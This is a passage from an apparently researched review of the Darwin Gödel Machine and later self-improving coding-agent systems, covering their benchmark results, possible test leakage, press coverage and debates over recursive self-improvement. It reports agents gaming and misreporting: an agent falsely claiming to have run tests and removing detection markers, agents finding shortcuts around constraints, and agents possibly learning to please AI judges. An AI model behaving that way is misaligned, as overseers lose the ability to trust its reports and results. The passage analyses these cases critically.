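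The SWE-bench tasks came from only three projects. Of the 200 tasks, 153 come from Django, a framework for building websites, and the other 47 come from Sphinx and Astropy. The first ten tasks, which decide whether a child agent is kept, are all from Django. An agent could in principle have adapted to the conventions of one codebase. The 28.9% score on Polyglot is good evidence against this, as is the instruction to o1 to propose only changes that help with any repository. The selection also does not look unusually easy, since OpenHands scored 53.0% on the full benchmark and 51.0% on these 200 tasks.

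A more serious worry is that o1 saw the benchmark's hidden tests when it diagnosed a failure, so it could have passed on information that let later agents answer those tasks from memory. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorized answers or overfitting to particular tests. The modifications that led to the best agent are general ones, such as better file editing and repeated attempts, and they also work on tasks from another benchmark. Access to the tests may still have helped o1 choose improvements that suit the original tasks especially well, and inspection would be unlikely to reveal this. Testing the agents on held-out SWE-bench tasks would have measured that effect.

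The evidence for acceleration is much weaker than the evidence for self-improvement. If agents became steadily better at improving themselves, one would hope to see progress speed up, or at least hold steady as the easy gains ran out. Node 24 had already reached 40.5%, so if the node numbers follow the order in which the agents appeared, the score rose by about 20 points over the first 24 attempts and by fewer than 10 over the next 56. This curve offers no positive evidence of acceleration, but later points may be harder to gain, so the slowdown does not prove that the agents had stopped getting better at self-modification. Zhang and colleagues say only that the DGM brings the field a step closer to self-accelerating systems, and they leave open whether a longer run would keep improving.

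## June 2025 to December 2026: reception, successors and later tests

Press coverage in mid-2025 discussed the DGM's most striking claim, that an AI system had rewritten itself. In *Past the event horizon?*, a newsletter column for Fortune, Kahn (2025) discussed the DGM alongside a blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman had called researchers' use of AI to speed up their own work a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but acknowledged that this was different from a system updating its own code without human help. Kahn presented the DGM as a step towards such a system, and concluded that Altman might be right that AI was past the "event horizon".

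Kahn's description overstates the agent's independence. It says the agent reads its own test logs, proposes a change and picks which earlier version to modify, but o1 read the logs and wrote the proposals, and a fixed formula determined which version to modify. Slashdot titled its post about Matthew Hutson's IEEE Spectrum article *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick*, which also presents better self-improvement as settled, although the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for better coding.

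The tool-hallucination experiment alarmed Kahn, who wrote that the DGM had "lied" about running tests and then tried to cheat. The experiment can't establish the intent those words imply, because the agent that removed the markers had never seen the checker.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026. In the abstract on the conference site, Zhang and colleagues still describe a path that "unfolds into endless innovation", a claim that a run of 80 iterations could not have tested.

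Whether rewriting a scaffold counts as self-improvement depends partly on what the agent includes. The DGM's agents change part of themselves if the agent is the whole program, including the model, but they change only the model's tools if the agent is the model alone. The Decoder called a successor that also leaves the model unchanged a step toward a true Gödel machine, but not yet one.

### Judging agents by their descendants

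Wang and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, developed that successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), because they doubted the DGM's method of choosing parents. The DGM favours agents with high scores, on the assumption that good coders will have good descendants. The team tested that assumption and proposed a replacement.

Their measure looks at an agent's clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, is the score one can expect from the best member of its clade when the search ends:

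CMP(*a*) = E[ max *U*(*a*′) ], with *a*′ ranging over the final clade of *a*,

where *U* is the share of tasks an agent solves. Nobody can know this value in the middle of a search, so HGM estimates it from the descendants that already exist. It adds up all the tasks that members of the clade have passed and divides by all the tasks they have attempted.

Suppose agent A passes 4 of 10 tasks and its two children pass 7 and 8 of 10. A's estimate is then 19/30, or 63%. Agent B passes 6 of 10, but its two children pass only 3 each, so B's estimate is 12/30, or 40%. HGM would usually build on A, even though B itself scored higher.

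To check the measure, Wang and colleagues took finished search trees and compared each method's estimate for an agent with the best score its descendants later reached. For HGM, they left out the branch containing that best descendant, since it included the result being predicted. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, with more weight given to estimates based on more tests, the correlation was 0.285 for the DGM's measure, which is the agent's own score, and 0.778 for HGM's. Without that weighting, the correlations were 0.406 and 0.512. On Polyglot, HGM's advantage was large with or without the weighting. An agent's own score therefore carries only a little information about how well its descendants will do.

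HGM also separates making agents from testing them. The DGM gives every working child a full batch of tasks, whereas HGM decides after each task whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. It draws a random value for each agent from a range that narrows as test results accumulate, and picks the agent with the highest value. Agents with few results therefore still get picked, while those that keep failing stop using up the budget.

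The paper includes a theorem linking CMP to the original Gödel machine. Anyone who knew the true CMP of every agent could make the same decisions about accepting rewrites as a Gödel machine would, under four conditions:

- Only the final agent's performance matters, and nothing earns reward along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, and their expected results don't depend on when they happen or on what came before.
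- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a fixed budget.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.

These conditions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard, since the original machine has a single life and its proof search uses up part of that limited time. The theorem also concerns the true CMP, which depends on the best descendant still to come, whereas HGM only estimates it by averaging over past descendants.

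For the direct comparison, Wang and colleagues gave each method the DGM's starting agent and at most 800 task attempts. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 rewrote the agents, which then used the cheaper GPT-5 mini to attempt the tasks. For Polyglot, the researchers used two Qwen3-Coder models in the same roles.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
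| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60. Its lead on Polyglot also seems to be two tasks, since the percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 59. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The saving in computer time is much larger, but some of it comes from HGM's scheduling, which starts a new job on each processor as soon as the last one ends. That part of the saving is not evidence that HGM chooses better parent agents.

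The table also provides a later test of the DGM. With newer models, the DGM still improved on its starting agent, gaining 13.3 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 in the original 2025 run. It started from a higher score this time and had far fewer attempts. The counts in the original paper imply that the original run used at least 2,850 attempts.

In a longer run of 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised its agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried that agent on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks, 207 of them not in SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5 mini, it solved 40.1% of those 207, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human design. The lead over SWE-agent is a single task, so the result supports the paper's claim of human-level design only in the sense that the agent matched a human design.

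### Making the improvement procedure editable

HGM changes how the search picks parents, but a fixed procedure still determines what each parent should improve. In *Hyperagents*, which first appeared in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues let the system rewrite that procedure. Zhang, the DGM's first author, did the work during an internship at Meta, and Clune was again a co-author.

A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the job that the system scores. The meta agent looks at earlier agents and their results, then edits the program, including its own code. This design matters most outside programming, because the DGM relies on the scored task and self-modification needing the same skill. In the paper's example, an agent that gets better at writing poetry would not get better at editing its own code as a result.

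On Polyglot, where the two skills overlap, the new system did about as well as the old one. Its median score on the full benchmark over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the DGM's rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The editable procedure had no visible advantage on this benchmark over the one that people had written for coding.

The other experiments covered two different jobs in a single run of 100 iterations. In paper review, an agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test was to get the robot's body as high as possible, which rewards jumping. Zhang and colleagues ran every method five times, and the median test scores were:

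| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM customized by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The hyperagents' leads over the original DGM and the two ablations are statistically significant, but their lead over the customized DGM is not. With five runs per side, the test that Zhang and colleagues used can reach the usual 5% threshold only if every pairing favors the same system, so a real but modest advantage could easily have gone undetected. The hyperagents clearly made the hand customization unnecessary.

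The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning that format. It may be the larger part, since an agent in one of the system's logs accepted 94% of papers and was still right 52% of the time. An agent could therefore score about 0.5 by answering in the right format and accepting almost every paper, and better judgement accounts for perhaps the last 0.2 of the rise to 0.710. The scoring rules made the format problem worse, because an agent that failed a short first test in either job got zero for the remaining tasks in both.

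### Measuring the ability to improve

Comparing whole searches mixes the skill of the modifier with luck in the search. *Hyperagents* includes a more direct measure, improvement@*k*. The experimenter keeps one meta agent unchanged and has it produce up to *k* new task agents from a starting one. Improvement@*k* is the test score of the best new agent, chosen on separate validation tasks, minus the test score of the starting agent. Because the meta agent can't change during this process, the result reflects how good it already was at producing improvements.

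Zhang and colleagues set *k* = 50 and tested the agents on a job none of them had practised, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The median improvement@50 was 0.0 for both the untrained meta agent and agents from the customized DGM's runs on paper review and robot rewards. It was 0.630 for hyperagents from runs on the same two jobs.

A further test transferred the two halves of the hyperagent separately. A trained meta agent with an untrained task agent scored 0.620, nearly the full benefit, while a trained task agent with an untrained meta agent scored 0.100. Most of the transferable benefit was therefore in the meta agent, the part that makes modifications. Some hyperagents had added code to track scores across generations. Others kept notes on which changes had worked and which had overcorrected, and consulted them before the next edit.

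This is stronger evidence than anything in the 2025 paper that agents can get better at making improvements, but the untrained grader again scored 0.0 because of how it presented its answers. A meta agent that had solved the same problem in paper review may have already known to look for it. The zero result for the DGM's agents is also limited, because they worked within the DGM's fixed diagnosis procedure on a task it was not designed for. It does not settle whether DGM agents get better at improving *coding* agents, as the original paper claimed.

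The head start from trained hyperagents did not last, either. When the whole system could keep modifying itself for 200 iterations, runs that started with trained hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 on maths grading and runs that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. If improvement compounded strongly, one would expect the faster early progress to lead to a clearly higher final score. In the November 2026 revision, Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, which they describe as a long-term motivation.

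### Cheaper and more elaborate searches

Other groups kept the DGM's basic loop and changed its most expensive or least informative steps. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (SIFT; Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) cuts the cost of testing. A language model compares each new agent's code with that of up to ten strong earlier agents, and the search uses the ranking to choose which agents to build on and which to test first. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, compared with about $6 for a 50-task Polyglot test.

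SIFT started from the DGM's first agent, used o3-mini to solve the tasks, and reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark after 30 steps, for about $150. Three repeat runs finished between 32.0% and 35.6%, all above the DGM's 30.7%. This is close to a replication of the DGM's Polyglot gain, since Fu and colleagues measured the same 14.2% for the starting agent. It isn't fully independent, because two of the three authors work at Sakana AI. The models that rewrote and judged the agents were also newer than the DGM's, so the search method may not explain all of the higher score.

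The DGM bases each change on one failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets an agent compare its attempts at several tasks, which helps to distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure, or study how an agent from another lineage handled a task that it had failed. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The first figure does not correspond to a whole number of the benchmark's 225 tasks, so the two scores may come from different sets of tasks, but that difference is very unlikely to explain such a large rise. Group-Evolving Agents, another 2026 system, also combines lineages, by having a group of agents carry out the self-improvement step together.

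All of these searches depend on a fixed test. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that a self-improving agent can get only as good as the test that scores it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents and anchors the process with reliable checks. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), the resulting paper-writing agents had acceptance rates 1.78 to 1.86 times as high as those of earlier self-improving agents, and the evolved graders were 9% more accurate. The accuracy result is firmer because it compares grades with known correct answers. The acceptance rates come from a panel of AI judges, and agents that evolve against AI evaluators might learn to score well with such judges without writing better papers.

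### Newer models and ageing benchmarks

By 2026 a score of 50% on SWE-bench Verified was much less impressive than it had been in May 2025. HGM's starting agent got 53.2% with GPT-5 mini before any self-modification, slightly more than the DGM had reached on its 200 tasks after two weeks of search. Wang and colleagues cite concerns that SWE-bench tasks have leaked into models' training data, which would let a model reproduce a fix from that data instead of working it out. They therefore tested their final agent on the smaller "Lite" version of SWE-bench-Live, a collection of more recent tasks. It solved 27.0%, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader, so the design still worked on tasks less likely to have leaked. The low absolute scores suggest that unfamiliar issues can be much harder to fix.

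Better scaffolds continued to help newer models, but by widely varying amounts. The DGM's original SWE-bench run eliminated about 38% of its starting agent's failures (30 of 80 percentage points). HGM's long run with GPT-5 mini eliminated about 18% (8.2 of 46.8), which fits the idea that scaffolds have less room to improve results when the model is stronger. The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot result suggests the opposite, since it eliminated more than four-fifths of the failures. Many Polyglot tasks may be within a recent model's ability once it has a good routine for testing and retrying.

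Liu and colleagues also ran their evolved scaffold with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it scored 96.9%, failing only seven of 225 tasks. The scaffold's contribution to that score depends on how the model would perform in a plain scaffold. With so few failures, the benchmark leaves little room to measure further self-improvement.

### From scaffolds to automated AI research

Sakana AI has since founded a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in Tokyo, and its announcement lists the DGM among the work the lab builds on. The lab aims for self-improvement that needs relatively little computation. Sakana AI says that in two years of building self-improving systems, it has seen modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment, and agents that find shortcuts around their constraints. It calls these failures the field's central engineering problem.

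The announcement is also relevant to the dispute about names. It describes four phases, including one the company calls recursive self-improvement, in which agents write and verify the code of their own underlying foundation architectures. The DGM does not do this, so by this standard it is a forerunner of recursive self-improvement. Elsewhere on the page, the company uses the term more loosely for its existing research.

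Axios reported in *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) that Richard Socher, an AI entrepreneur, was raising hundreds of millions of dollars from investors for a start-up that aimed to have AI write the code for AI. The start-up's possible valuation was around $4 billion, according to the article.

Meanwhile, the largest AI companies were using their models to help build the next ones. By mid-2026, Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that code output per person had risen eightfold. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that AI systems could soon design, build and train more capable successors on their own, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

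This work can produce a model with new abilities by improving a company's training code or data, whereas the DGM leaves its underlying model unchanged. People still direct much of the process, but the DGM builds on its modifications without a person approving them first. According to Der Spiegel (2026), developers at Anthropic had to check Claude's code line by line because too much of it didn't work. Yang, a researcher who spoke to the magazine, does not consider this genuine recursive self-improvement and sees verification as the real gap on the way to autonomous systems.

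The DGM didn't need human approval because it worked on tasks that come with tests, which take minutes or hours to run. A change to how a company trains its models may take far longer to assess, and its effects are harder to reduce to one score. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is making AI research much easier but argues that this won't lead to a fast takeoff. By contrast, Willison (2026) quotes a prediction that Claude will discover "compute multipliers" (ways to get more out of the same computation) "entirely by itself", and that their number will then grow faster and faster.
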